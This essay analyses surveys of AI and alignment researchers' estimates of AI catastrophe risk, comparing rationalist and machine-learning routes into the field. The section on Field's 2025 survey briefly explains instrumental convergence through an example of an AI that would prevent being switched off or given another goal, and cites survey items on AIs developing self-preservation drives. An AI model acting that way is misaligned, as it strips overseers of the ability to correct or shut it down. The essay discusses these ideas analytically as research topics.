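In Clarke's survey, 69% of respondents said they now gave the "Superintelligence" scenario a lower probability than they had in their first year in AI safety or governance. The scenario is close to Yudkowsky and Bostrom's original case for worrying about AI, so this might mean that the field became less worried as it moved away from its rationalist roots.

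But the respondents were reporting a change in their estimate for one scenario, and their overall estimates could have moved in either direction. Suppose a researcher initially put the chance of catastrophe at 20% and attributed 60% of that to "Superintelligence", giving that scenario a 12% chance. If the researcher later raised the overall estimate to 30% but attributed only a fifth of it to "Superintelligence", the estimate for that scenario would halve to 6%.

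Clarke and colleagues similarly pointed out that respondents might have come to think some other catastrophe would happen first, without finding the scenario's premises any less plausible. Almost all the alternative scenarios had become prominent only in the previous four years or so, and anyone who joined the field before then had fewer scenarios to divide the probability between.

People who join a field because of a particular argument tend to join when they find it most convincing, so some later decline in their confidence in it is also likely. By 2020, a LessWrong reader who came to alignment because of Yudkowsky's essays and a machine-learning researcher who had never believed in a sudden takeover by a single system might both have worried mainly about Christiano's scenarios, and they could have given the same answers.

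## The AI Impacts surveys of machine learning authors

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a Berkeley research project that Katja Grace leads, has run four surveys of people who publish machine-learning research, most of whom never move into alignment. The typical respondent has put the chance of human extinction or something comparable at 5% or 10%. That is about the same as the 10% median among safety and governance researchers in 2020, and far below the estimates from MIRI. The surveys measure opinion in the field that some alignment researchers came from, but they are much weaker evidence of what those alignment researchers think, because people who give up one line of research to work on alignment are unlikely to be typical of their former colleagues.

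### Earlier comparisons between fields

Müller and Bostrom's poll of 2012 and 2013 was closer to a direct comparison, since it covered both theorists and technical researchers. As Alexander recalled it, the theorists' estimate was nearly three times as high as the technical researchers'. This would fit the idea that people who approach AI through abstract argument worry more than people who build it, but the theorists could have included philosophers who had never heard of LessWrong.

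A later comparison found a smaller gap. In 2022 Karger and colleagues ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. Grace and colleagues report that the tournament's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 4.75% among 15 specialists in existential risk and 3% among AI experts. The margins of error were wide, at roughly 2% to 14% for the specialists and 0.5% to 10% for the AI experts, so the two groups may not have differed.

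### The 2023 survey

The AI Impacts surveys cover only people who publish at leading AI venues, so they leave out the theorists. In the 2023 survey, the largest of the four, Grace and colleagues asked each respondent one of three randomly assigned questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Cause and time span in the question | People | Mean | Median | Gave at least 10% |
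|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no deadline | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, no deadline | 661 | 19.4% | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% | 41% |

The question about control is narrower than the first, since losing control of AI is only one way that AI could bring about such an outcome. Its answers should therefore have been lower, but they were higher. With groups this large, chance would produce a three-point difference between the means less than 1% of the time. So rewording the question moved the median from 5% to 10%.

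In a broader question, everyone was also asked to assume that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than people will exist at some point, and to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was again 5%, but the mean was only 9%. Assuming that such machines will exist should, if anything, have raised the estimates. Perhaps the most worried people gave lower estimates because they had to leave room for the good outcomes.

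The averages conceal a lot of disagreement. On the first extinction question, half the respondents gave 5% or less, so the other half must have averaged at least 27% to bring the mean up to 16.2%:

2 × 16.2 − 5 = 27.4

This is close to the average of about 28% on the misalignment question in Bensinger's survey among the 22 people who named an employer other than MIRI. The two surveys asked different questions, so the match proves little. But it does show that an alignment field could reach a similar average by recruiting from the more worried half of machine-learning authors, even if none of its members had read LessWrong.

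A few respondents were alignment researchers. The participants who let Grace and colleagues publish their names include Neel Nanda and Dan Hendrycks, both well known for safety research. There were presumably too few alignment researchers among the 2,778 respondents to affect the averages much. The published data are anonymous, so nobody can compare these researchers' answers with everyone else's.

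### Who gave higher estimates

Respondents in universities and in companies had the same median estimate of extinction or disempowerment, 5%. Grace and colleagues found larger differences by region and by how much respondents had thought about the question. The median was 10% for those who took their first degree in Asia, compared with 5% for North America and Europe. It was 9% for those who had thought about the question "a lot" or "a great deal", compared with 5% for those who had thought about it little or very little.

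The regional gap is at least as large as the gap by amount of thought, and it is hard to see how the rationalist community could have caused it. People educated in Asia also expected machines to outperform humans at every task 11 years sooner than other respondents did, so an expectation of more powerful AI may partly explain the gap. A five-point gap between two groups of AI researchers can arise even if neither group has had more contact with rationalist ideas than the other.

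Respondents with long experience in machine learning gave slightly lower estimates. On the broader question, 58% of all respondents gave the worst outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 48% of those who had spent 20 years or more in their current field. Among respondents with at least 10,000 citations, the figure was 56%, close to the overall share.

None of these splits separates respondents by whether they had worked on safety or had read arguments about AI risk. The closest substitute is how much thought they had given the subject, but it is not a very good one, because someone could think hard about superhuman AI for years while trying to build it without reading any of Yudkowsky's essays.

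### Does thinking about the risk raise estimates?

Grace and colleagues mention two possible explanations for the gap between 9% and 5% and don't choose between them. The arguments for worrying may be better than they first appear, so that people's estimates go up as they think them through, or people who are already worried may spend more time thinking about the subject. Grace and colleagues also say that thinking more about a topic presumably improves predictions about it, which would be a reason to trust the higher figure if the first explanation were right.

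Their paper also has a table with a far larger difference, in which 71% of the people who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave more than 10% to an extremely bad outcome, against 34% of those who had thought little. These figures are hard to believe. The first group had 1,113 people and the second 621, so together they would have given about 1,000 answers above 10%. But only 38% of the 2,704 people who answered the question, or about 1,030, gave 10% or more. That would leave only about 30 such answers among the other 970 people, who had presumably thought a moderate amount. Another table in the same paper puts the median for extremely bad outcomes at 5% both for people who had thought more and for people who had thought less. The gap between 9% and 5% on the extinction questions is therefore safer to rely on, though it does not appear on this broader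 question.

Events between the 2022 and 2023 surveys provide a rough test of the first reading. ChatGPT came out and two widely signed letters about the dangers of AI received a lot of publicity, so machine-learning researchers must have heard the case for worrying more often. The mean answer to the general extinction question rose only from 15.7% to 16.2%, and the median stayed at 5%. The mean for "extremely bad" outcomes on the broader question fell from 14% to 9%. Only 149 people answered the general extinction question in 2022, so a rise of three or four points could have gone unnoticed, and researchers who heard about the letters may not have thought carefully about their claims. Still, these results show no sign that exposure alone makes machine-learning researchers much more worried.

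People who seek out the subject can be far more worried than machine-learning authors. Before a public event about AI risk at Harvard, the audience answered an adapted version of the general extinction question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives their mean as 50.5%, about three times the mean among AI researchers. The paper lists several possible reasons for the difference, including the audience's choice to attend, small changes to the wording, answers in bands instead of exact numbers, and more than two years of AI progress between the surveys. The audience's choice to attend fits the second reading, in which worry comes before interest. But some of them may have become worried by thinking about AI long before they decided to attend, so the result doesn't show whether the worry or the interest came first.

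To find out whether thinking about the arguments raises estimates or worry leads researchers to think about them, surveyors would have to question the same researchers before and after they had studied the arguments. But for the comparison between entry routes, both explanations imply that machine-learning researchers who take up alignment should give higher estimates than the 5% that was typical of machine-learning authors in 2023. They will become more worried as they work on alignment if thinking raises estimates, and were already more worried than their colleagues before they moved if worry leads to thinking.

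### The December 2024 survey

The fourth survey, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026, about 21 months after respondents answered it. Portfolio.hu, a Hungarian business news site, reports that AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at the same six venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%, and analysed 1,580 of them after excluding people it had invited by mistake. On the general question about extinction or disempowerment, the mean estimate was 18.3% and the median 10%.

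The median had doubled since 2023, but opinion had changed much less than that suggests. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers like 5% and 10%, so the median can jump from one to the other when a small number of people change their minds. In 2024, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% when Portfolio.hu counts all three versions of the extinction question together. The same calculation for 2023 gives:

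(1,321 × 0.47 + 661 × 0.51 + 655 × 0.41) / 2,637 ≈ 0.465

So the share giving at least 10% rose by four or five percentage points, to more than half. The mean across the three versions rose from about 16.6% to 18.2%.

Part of this small rise could come from changes in who replied. The response rate fell from 17% in 2022 to 15% in 2023, and then to 10%. If it was mainly less worried people who stopped replying, the average would go up without anyone changing their mind. Removing 472 people in 2024 may also make the two years harder to compare. In 2023 the surveyors looked for some email addresses outside the authors' papers, so some of that year's respondents may also have been the wrong people.

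The sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which, according to the surveyors, have published less and less at the six venues. This is a more serious limitation for comparing entry routes, because those companies' laboratories are among the main places from which machine-learning researchers move into alignment, and some have their own alignment teams. Portfolio.hu's figures combine all respondents, so they do not show whether those who worked on safety gave higher estimates.

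### The dispute over who replied

About 85% of the people invited to the 2023 survey did not take part. Those who did may have been unusually worried about AI or unusually excited by it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. How this would affect estimates of catastrophe is unclear. Optimists may expect powerful AI to arrive sooner, which gives them more reason to worry, but they may also expect it to turn out well.

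Grace and colleagues tried to prevent this kind of bias by paying respondents $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes, sending at least four reminders, and describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress". But the emails gave the names and affiliations of some of the surveyors and linked to earlier surveys, so a recipient who looked these up could have worked out what the survey would ask.

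They also checked for bias afterwards, using public information on random samples of 369 people who had replied and 589 who had not. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as people on the list generally. These differences probably matter little, because estimates of extinction risk were similar in industry and universities, seniority had little effect, and women made up only about a tenth of each sample.

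This check covers background and not opinion. Two professors of the same age, with equally many citations, could look identical in it even if one thinks AI risk is nonsense and deletes the invitation for that reason. The surveyors' best answer is that few respondents had a strong prior interest. Only 10.3% said they had thought a great deal about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Suppose this group averaged 50% on the general extinction question, which is probably too high. Leaving all of them out would lower the mean from 16.2% to about 12%:

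(16.2 − 0.103 × 50) / 0.897 ≈ 12.3

An excess of very worried respondents therefore cannot account for most of the result, but it is harder to rule out a shortage of people who dismiss the subject. If nonrespondents would have given estimates half as high on average as respondents did, the mean for everyone invited would be about 9%. That would still be high for a disaster on this scale, but the gap between machine-learning authors and alignment researchers would be wider than the published figures suggest.

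### The dispute over funding and framing

The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Open Philanthropy, which has funded much of the alignment field, paid for the 2023 survey. The paper's acknowledgments list Carlsmith and Rose among the many people who helped. The surveyors were close to people who already took catastrophe from AI seriously, and this could have influenced the questions and their wording. It is much less likely to have influenced the analysis, since the surveyors registered their plans in advance and published the full questions and the anonymous data.

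Surveys by other teams have also found serious concern among a large minority of AI researchers. In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues put the question about five outcomes to authors from two of the same conferences, and 524 replied. According to Grace and colleagues, the median for an extremely bad outcome was 2%, against 5% in each of AI Impacts' surveys from 2016 to 2023. That is lower but not very different, and the two teams were not fully independent, because Zhang had worked on the 2016 survey with Grace. In 2022 Michael and colleagues surveyed researchers in computational linguistics, and 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

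Another complaint is that the headline figures come from a small part of the sample. In 2022, 738 people took part but only 149 answered the general extinction question. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that everyone who completed the survey was asked about outcomes like extinction twice, in the broader question and in a more direct one. Each person was randomly assigned a direct question, so the 149 had not chosen to answer theirs. AI Impacts adds that in 2023 the median was 5% on three of the four questions and 10% on the other.

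This is a good reply to the charge that a few enthusiasts produced the result, and it supports the claim that the typical author sees at least a 5% chance of something like extinction. It supports the mean estimates less well. The same population averaged 9% on the broader question and between 14% and 19% on the direct ones, so the gap between machine-learning authors and alignment researchers can change by several points depending on which question is used.

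Critics might also object that people give far lower estimates when they see examples of other unlikely events, as the Forecasting Research Institute found with the general public. Grace and colleagues accept that something similar could happen with AI researchers, but think that mathematical training would make the effect smaller. They also point out that respondents who had thought more about the risk gave higher estimates, although people used to reasoning about rare events might be expected to give lower ones. This weakens the objection only if those respondents had thought about the risk before they became worried about it.

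### Why only 3% name existential risk as their main concern

In a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question, according to Portfolio.hu. This seems to contradict the findings above, but the site points out that the study used a different sample and method, and that a person can take an extreme risk seriously while worrying more about other problems day to day.

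The two measures would differ even if the same people had answered both. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that AI eventually causes human extinction, and is almost certain that it will fill the next election with fake videos. This person would give 10% as their probability of extinction but may well name misinformation as their main concern, because it is more likely and will happen sooner. Only one concern can come first in the answer to an open question, so even a concern that most people share can almost disappear from the results.

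AI Impacts' own survey shows something similar. In December 2024, respondents rated how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, and could give high ratings to as many as they liked. Portfolio.hu reports that 83% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. The figures were 46% and 43% for two scenarios in which powerful AI has badly set goals or causes a catastrophe. Many of the respondents who rated those two scenarios highly would presumably have named something else if they had been limited to one answer.

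Thinking a problem is important also doesn't lead most researchers to work on it. In 2023, Grace and colleagues showed respondents a summary of computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that advanced AI will give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. Of the respondents, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI. But they did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems.

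Priorities may therefore distinguish alignment researchers from other machine-learning researchers better than probability estimates do. If those who move into alignment come mainly from the roughly 3% who put existential risk first, a survey of all machine-learning authors provides almost no information about their estimates. That 3% would contribute 1.8 percentage points to the overall mean if their estimates averaged 60%, and 0.3 points if they averaged 10%. Either contribution could easily fit within a mean of 18%, so researchers who move into alignment could be nearly as pessimistic as MIRI's staff or less worried than their former colleagues.

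## The 2024 AE Studio survey of alignment researchers

AE Studio, a software consultancy that also does alignment research, surveyed alignment researchers, a group that AI Impacts' surveys barely reach. About 125 replied in early 2024, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports that most did not think research was on track to solve alignment, and that over 60% supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. But no respondent gave a probability of catastrophe, and almost all had found the survey through LessWrong. The survey therefore provides little evidence on whether researchers from machine learning are less worried than those from the rationalist community.

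### Who replied

Berg invited people to take the survey in a LessWrong post of 3 February 2024, *Survey for alignment researchers*. A reader asked whether someone who had taken an introductory course or joined a training programme counted as an alignment researcher. AE Studio replied that it would encourage "anyone who is associated with alignment" to take part, and that the form would record such differences.

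For each eligible reply, AE Studio gave $40 to an AI safety organisation that the respondent chose from a list. It gave $3,720 in 93 donations, so about 30 of the 125 replies led to no donation. Some of these presumably came from people without current funding for alignment work, who were ineligible, and others arrived after 9 March, when the donations stopped.

Unlike AI Impacts' direct payments to respondents, this reward appeals most to people who already want AI safety organisations to have more money.

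Most respondents were under 30, and only about 40% had been in the field for two years or more. One reader, who had started the survey but not finished it, suspected that the sample was mainly junior people without full-time positions. The surveyors replied that about 80% had funding for their work and about 75% had been doing it for more than a year. Both could be right, since a grant-funded researcher in their second year is still fairly junior. However, 18% said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation, though some of these organisations may have been very small.

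Respondents named about two dozen employers, including Meta, FHI, MATS and Carnegie Mellon University. One respondent was enough to put an organisation on the list, so it shows the variety of employers but not how many people came from machine-learning companies. Nobody named MIRI, DeepMind or CHAI. Any MIRI staff who took part therefore kept their employer private, so nobody can repeat Bensinger's comparison with these answers.

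### Agreement in place of a probability

Respondents rated statements, including those about a pause and about being on track, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Most thought current research does not cover the plausible approaches well, and most did not expect AGI, meaning AI with roughly human-level general ability, within five years.

None of these ratings can be converted into a p(doom). Support for a pause, for example, also depends on how much someone thinks it would reduce the risk and what its downsides would be. One researcher might strongly agree with a pause because they think a 5% risk of killing everyone is too high when a few years' delay would allow better safety work. Another who puts the risk at 60% might also strongly agree, while a third with the same 60% estimate might strongly disagree because they expect a pause to hand the lead to less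 careful developers.

Similarly, a researcher may think alignment research is far from "on track" and still put the chance of catastrophe at 3%, because they expect companies to hold back until it catches up.

Political values may also affect the answers. Berg and colleagues trained a classifier to predict respondents' positions from their scores on personality and moral-values tests. The most useful score for predicting responses to the statement about a pause was how much a person valued liberty, which in this test includes resisting government control. The classifier did not use estimates of risk, so the result does not show whether liberty matters more than fear of catastrophe. But it suggests that two people with the same p(doom) could rate a pause differently because one of them dislikes regulation.

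The result on a pause makes it unlikely that most alignment researchers think the risk is negligible. But it doesn't help much with the comparison, because someone who put the risk at 5%, the typical answer among machine-learning authors in 2023, could easily support a pause too.

### Misjudging their colleagues

Respondents also predicted how the alignment community as a whole would rate each statement, and they expected it to be more pessimistic than they were. They thought their colleagues generally expected AGI within five years, and they underestimated how many colleagues hoped for significant progress on alignment before AGI arrived. Researchers can hold this hope and still think the field is not on track, since significant progress can fall short of a solution.

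A parallel survey of about 250 effective altruists found something similar. Respondents predicted that their community would rate work on AI risk "very promising", but most of them rated it only "somewhat promising".

One explanation is that people form their impression of a community from its most prominent members. Some of the alignment researchers complained in their written comments that the field was small, insular and too influenced by a few thought leaders. If the best-known members are unusually pessimistic, the rest of the community will seem more pessimistic than it is. This could also make rationalists seem more worried than they are, because Yudkowsky is much better known than the typical LessWrong reader who works on alignment.

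But the predictions may have been more accurate than they look. Respondents were predicting the views of the whole community, but the surveyors could compare these predictions only with the answers of the 125 people who replied. If the most pessimistic researchers ignored the survey, the predictions could have been accurate for the field even though they were wrong for the sample. This is more plausible because MIRI is not on the list of employers.

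People also don't always err in the same direction. The forum readers who guessed at Bensinger's results in 2021 guessed too low. CaML's *Community polls on alignment controversies II* is a later set of forum polls that a panel of 15 alignment researchers also answered. It began from the observation that people had very different intuitions about where the community stood. Impressions of which group is more worried are weak evidence until someone checks them against each group's own answers.

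### Recruiting through LessWrong

Even if AE Studio had asked respondents how likely they thought AI catastrophe was and how they entered the field, its sample would have been badly suited to comparing the two groups. A machine-learning researcher who works on alignment at a university or company and never visits LessWrong was unlikely to see the invitation, so the machine-learning entrants who did see it were those with the most exposure to rationalist writing.

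This could hide most of a real gap. Imagine 100 alignment researchers from each route, with the rationalist group averaging 40%. Of the machine-learning group, 20 read LessWrong and average 35%, while the other 80 don't and average 15%. The true average for the machine-learning group is then 19%:

(20 × 35 + 80 × 15) / 100 = 19

The gap between the routes is 21 percentage points, but a survey that recruits only on LessWrong would find five.

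It could also exaggerate the gap. Some people who came to alignment through LessWrong no longer read it. If the less worried were more likely to leave, perhaps because they tired of the pessimism, the rationalists still on the site would have higher estimates than everyone who came to alignment that way. Nobody has measured either effect, so we can't correct for them. A larger sample wouldn't help, because a thousand replies to the same post would have the same bias.

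The survey also has no response rate to give a rough idea of the problem, as AI Impacts' surveys did, because nobody knows how many alignment researchers saw AE Studio's post and ignored it. AE Studio put the invitation on the Alignment Forum as well, but that is LessWrong's companion site for alignment research and would have reached many of the same people.

Reading LessWrong does not make someone a rationalist, and respondents seem to have distinguished alignment researchers from rationalists. One optional question asked how the typical alignment researcher differs from, among others, the "typical rationalist type". The surveyors had a language model summarise the replies, and the differences it listed include a scientific or technical background and practical work on AI systems. Respondents were describing the typical researcher, though, and not necessarily how they themselves had entered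 the field.

### What the public data could still test

AE Studio released the anonymised answers with a tool for filtering and comparing them. The published description lists questions on demographics, community involvement, current role, personality, moral values and opinions about the field, but none on how respondents came to alignment or what they worked on before. Respondents who entered the field by different routes therefore can't be compared directly.

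A reanalysis could use respondents' research preferences as another stand-in. Respondents were most enthusiastic about testing what AI systems can do and about interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. They were least enthusiastic about theory, which includes corrigibility, the problem of building an AI that lets people correct it or switch it off. MIRI did much of the early work on corrigibility. If respondents who favour theory are also more likely to support a pause and to say the field is not on track, that would be some evidence that a MIRI-like outlook goes with greater pessimism, even in a sample with no known MIRI staff.

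The test would detect only a large difference. If the 125 respondents split evenly into those who like theory and those who don't, their support for a pause would have to differ by about 17 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Liking theory would also be a rough proxy for belonging to the rationalist community, because a mathematician with no connection to LessWrong may like theory, and a LessWrong reader may work full time on interpretability.

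It would also be useful to check how long respondents have worked in the field. Someone who joined in 2018 had fewer routes into alignment than someone who joined in 2023, and has had more time to change their mind. If earlier entrants favour theory and are more pessimistic, the apparent effect of research taste might be an effect of when people joined.

### LessWrong's own community survey

LessWrong readers have surveyed each other since 2009, and their surveys ask for probabilities, which AE Studio's did not. *2022 Survey Results*, by Screwtape, the pseudonymous reader who now runs the survey, reports 186 replies, far below the peak of 3,083 in 2016. The question closest to p(doom) was about "Global Catastrophic Risk", and the answers had a mean of 59.2% and a median of 70%. In the next year's survey, which had 558 replies, the mean was 57.6% and the median was 65%.

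These numbers look much higher than any alignment organisation's average except MIRI's, but they may be estimates of the chance of avoiding catastrophe. The heading named a catastrophe, but the question was about the chance that humanity would reach 2100 without one that kills more than 90% of people. An answer of 70% therefore meant a 30% chance of disaster, unless the respondent had read only the heading. Screwtape pointed out the mismatch when reporting the 2023 results.

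Nobody knows how many people read the sentence each way. In 2022 a quarter of the answers were 30% or lower and another quarter were above 88%. We would expect such a spread if people read the sentence both ways, though real disagreement could also produce it. The 2024 survey, whose results LessWrong's *Surveys* page dates to March 2025, fixed the ambiguity by adding the word "not", though one reader complained that the sentence then contained two negatives.

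The question covers any catastrophe that kills enough people, including a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. It would not cover an AI takeover that left most people alive but powerless. Most of the questions about AI concern dates. In 2022, after Screwtape removed the impossible and the most extreme answers, the median forecast for the singularity, when AI progress is supposed to transform the world beyond recognition, was 2043.

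The published results do not split the catastrophe answers by occupation. Respondents gave their field of work, and 32 of them (18%) chose AI in 2022. They also reported how much they had read of the *Sequences*, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on reasoning, and about 40% had read all or nearly all of it. A reanalysis of the data could check whether people working in AI answer differently from other readers, and whether those who have read more of the *Sequences* are more worried. How much someone has read of the *Sequences* is a more direct measure of their exposure to rationalist ideas than where they work.

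The 2022 sample is too small to detect a difference unless it is large. It had 32 people in AI and about 130 others, and their answers varied so much that the two averages would have to be about 12 points apart to be clearly distinguishable from chance. The 2023 survey had 82 people in AI, which lowers that threshold to about eight points. Both surveys also group people who train advertising models with people who work on alignment, and everyone in the comparison had at least some connection to the rationalist community.

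## The 2025 survey of familiarity with AI safety concepts

Severin Field asked 111 AI experts how well they knew some AI safety terms and how far they agreed with various statements about the risks. In his results, published in 2025, the least worried experts knew the terms least well. Some of the terms came partly or wholly from the rationalist community, but one of the largest gaps in familiarity was for a term that machine-learning researchers introduced, so the results are only weak evidence that rationalist writing makes people more pessimistic. Field also didn't ask for a probability of catastrophe.

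### Who took part

Field invited about 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. About 10% replied, though he had an exact count of invitations only for the people he emailed. Respondents needed either a master's-level understanding of machine learning or at least a year of relevant work. He grouped them by career into academia, industry and AI safety.

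The safety researchers came mainly from ERA, a fellowship programme in Cambridge. ERA paid for the survey, and Field ran it while he was a fellow there, so some of these respondents were probably his colleagues.

Respondents rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The groups' average ratings for two of the statements were:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
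|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

Academics and people in industry were close to neutral on both statements, while safety researchers firmly rejected them.

The survey probably included only about seven safety researchers, judging by their average ratings, which are all multiples of one seventh (11/7 is 1.57 and 9/7 is 1.29). Fourteen people could produce the same averages, but only if their ratings for every statement happened to add up to an even number.

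These gaps are unlikely to be due to chance, even with only seven people. If there were seven, their ratings of the statement about turning AIs off added up to nine, and the lowest possible total was seven, so none of them can have agreed with it. At least five must have disagreed that the risks are overstated. But we can learn little about safety researchers in general from seven people, mostly from one fellowship. They are also too few to divide by entry route, and all of them had some training or experience in machine learning.

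### Where the terms came from

Field asked respondents to rate their knowledge of eight terms, from "never heard of it" to "know it well". All eight terms were real, so Field could not identify from the ratings which respondents overstated their knowledge.

Four terms came from machine learning. Almost everyone knew "machine learning algorithms" and "logistic regression", a standard way to estimate the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. Fewer knew "empirical risk minimization", which means choosing the model with the smallest average error on the training data, or "Markov random fields", a way to model many uncertain quantities that depend on their neighbours. About two in five respondents were unfamiliar with Markov random fields.

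The safety terms were AI alignment, scalable oversight, instrumental convergence and coherent extrapolated volition. Familiarity with the last is the best sign that someone has read rationalist writing. Yudkowsky (2004) proposed the idea in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* to answer what a very powerful AI should do for people. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his request without helping him. Yudkowsky wanted an AI to work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and to act where those wishes agree.

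The organisation that published the essay later became MIRI. According to LessWrong's wiki entry *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky considered the idea obsolete almost as soon as he published it. A machine-learning researcher would have little reason to come across it at work, and only 8% of Field's respondents, about nine people, said they knew it well or fairly well.

Instrumental convergence has a more mixed history. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argued that an AI with a harmless goal could still behave harmfully. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) named the idea and argued more generally that some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal, so many intelligent systems are likely to pursue them. Suppose an AI's only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. It can calculate more digits with more computers, so it has a reason to acquire them. It would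 stop calculating if someone switched it off or gave it another goal, so it also has a reason to prevent both.

Omohundro presented his paper at a conference on AGI and Bostrom published his in a philosophy journal, so people could come across the idea without reading LessWrong. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018), one of the two reviews from which Field chose his safety terms, has a short section on it. Gallow, a philosopher, uses decision theory in *Instrumental Convergence?* to test whether the idea is true, so someone could know the term very well without being convinced.

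Scalable oversight came from machine learning. It means supervising AI systems on tasks that people find hard to check, such as summarising a whole book. *AI Alignment* (2023), the other review Field used, credits the term to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), written by researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. When that paper came out, Olah described most earlier discussion of AI safety as "very hypothetical and speculative" in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (2016), and wanted to ground it in real machine-learning research.

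Researchers can study scalable oversight with existing systems. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere had people work on difficult tasks with the help of an unreliable chatbot. The people did substantially better than the chatbot alone, and better than they did without it. Knowing the term "scalable oversight" is therefore, if anything, a sign that someone came to alignment through machine learning.

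Nearly half of respondents (47%) knew the term "AI alignment" well or fairly well, so familiarity with it is a poor sign of either route. Fewer knew scalable oversight (23%) or instrumental convergence (21%) that well. Field also writes that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but he reports that 63% were unfamiliar with it. The remaining 16% presumably knew something about it, so the share who had heard of it was probably closer to 37%.

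### Tools and agents

Field found that respondents' beliefs clustered into two views of AI, as a controllable tool and as an uncontrollable agent. The three tool beliefs were that future AIs will have no goals or drives of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. Agent beliefs included the claims that sufficiently advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

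Two of these five statements are about how worried people should be. Low concern is therefore part of Field's definition of the tool view, so the finding that people with this view are less worried is not very informative.

About 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned, and Field's figures imply that about 35% thought we can always turn AIs off, so at least 12% must have agreed with both statements. Someone could consistently hold both views if, for example, they expected AI to remain obedient but feared what a government might do with it.

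*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) nevertheless describes one group as having a low p(doom) and the other as having a high one. This is a reasonable guess about averages, but the survey can't confirm it because ratings of agreement don't convert into probabilities. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites Field among its sources for the wide range of p(doom) estimates. His paper mentions public estimates by well-known researchers, but his respondents did not give estimates of their own.

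One of the strongest correlations in the survey was between respondents' views of the risk and when they wanted AGI. They could answer never, eventually but not soon, soon but not as fast as possible, or as fast as possible. As with AE Studio's statement about a pause, though, their answers depend on more than how dangerous they think AGI is.

Field relates his two groups to a distinction that the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt drew in 2022. In Steinhardt's engineering approach, people start from problems in existing AI systems and ask which will get worse. In the philosophy approach, they think about the limits of very advanced systems, using thought experiments that would be implausible for today's systems. Field says that his own divide is related to Steinhardt's but not the same, although Steinhardt's sounds like the difference between the machine-learning and rationalist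 routes. Steinhardt co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, so a researcher can take the engineering approach and still work on the risks.

### Did people who knew the terms worry more?

People who knew the safety terms were generally more worried, but the link was fairly weak. The correlation between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" and agreeing that the risks are overstated was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers.

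Field also compared people who knew a term well or fairly well with everyone else. Of those who knew scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the others. Of those who knew instrumental convergence, 29% thought that future AIs would be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41% of the others. Chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the second about a quarter of the time.

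These comparisons involve different statements, so they don't show which term is associated with more worry. But the clearer gap is for the term from machine learning, which doesn't fit well with the idea that rationalist writing in particular makes people worry. Reading about AI safety from any source might have the same effect.

The few safety researchers may account for part of that gap. About 26 people knew scalable oversight, and about four of them agreed that we can always turn AIs off. If there were seven safety researchers and all of them knew the term, none was among those four. Without them, the share who agreed would be:

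4 / (26 − 7) ≈ 0.21

That is still well below 41%, but only 19 people are left in the group, so the difference could plausibly be due to chance. Part of the apparent effect of knowing a term may therefore be the difference between people who work on safety and people who don't.

Nor do people need to know the terms to be worried. Since 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned and 63% were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, at least 40% of the sample must have been both concerned and unfamiliar with it:

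77 + 63 − 100 = 40

About half (51%) also agreed that advanced AIs would develop drives for self-preservation. By the same reasoning, at least 14% believed this without being familiar with the usual term for it. Using familiarity with the term as a stand-in for exposure to the argument would misclassify these people.

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. This may be true of some respondents, but others gave reasons for their scepticism. One wrote that current language models lack the reasoning needed to produce new knowledge and have no goals of their own. Another did not believe that neural networks could ever lead to AGI.

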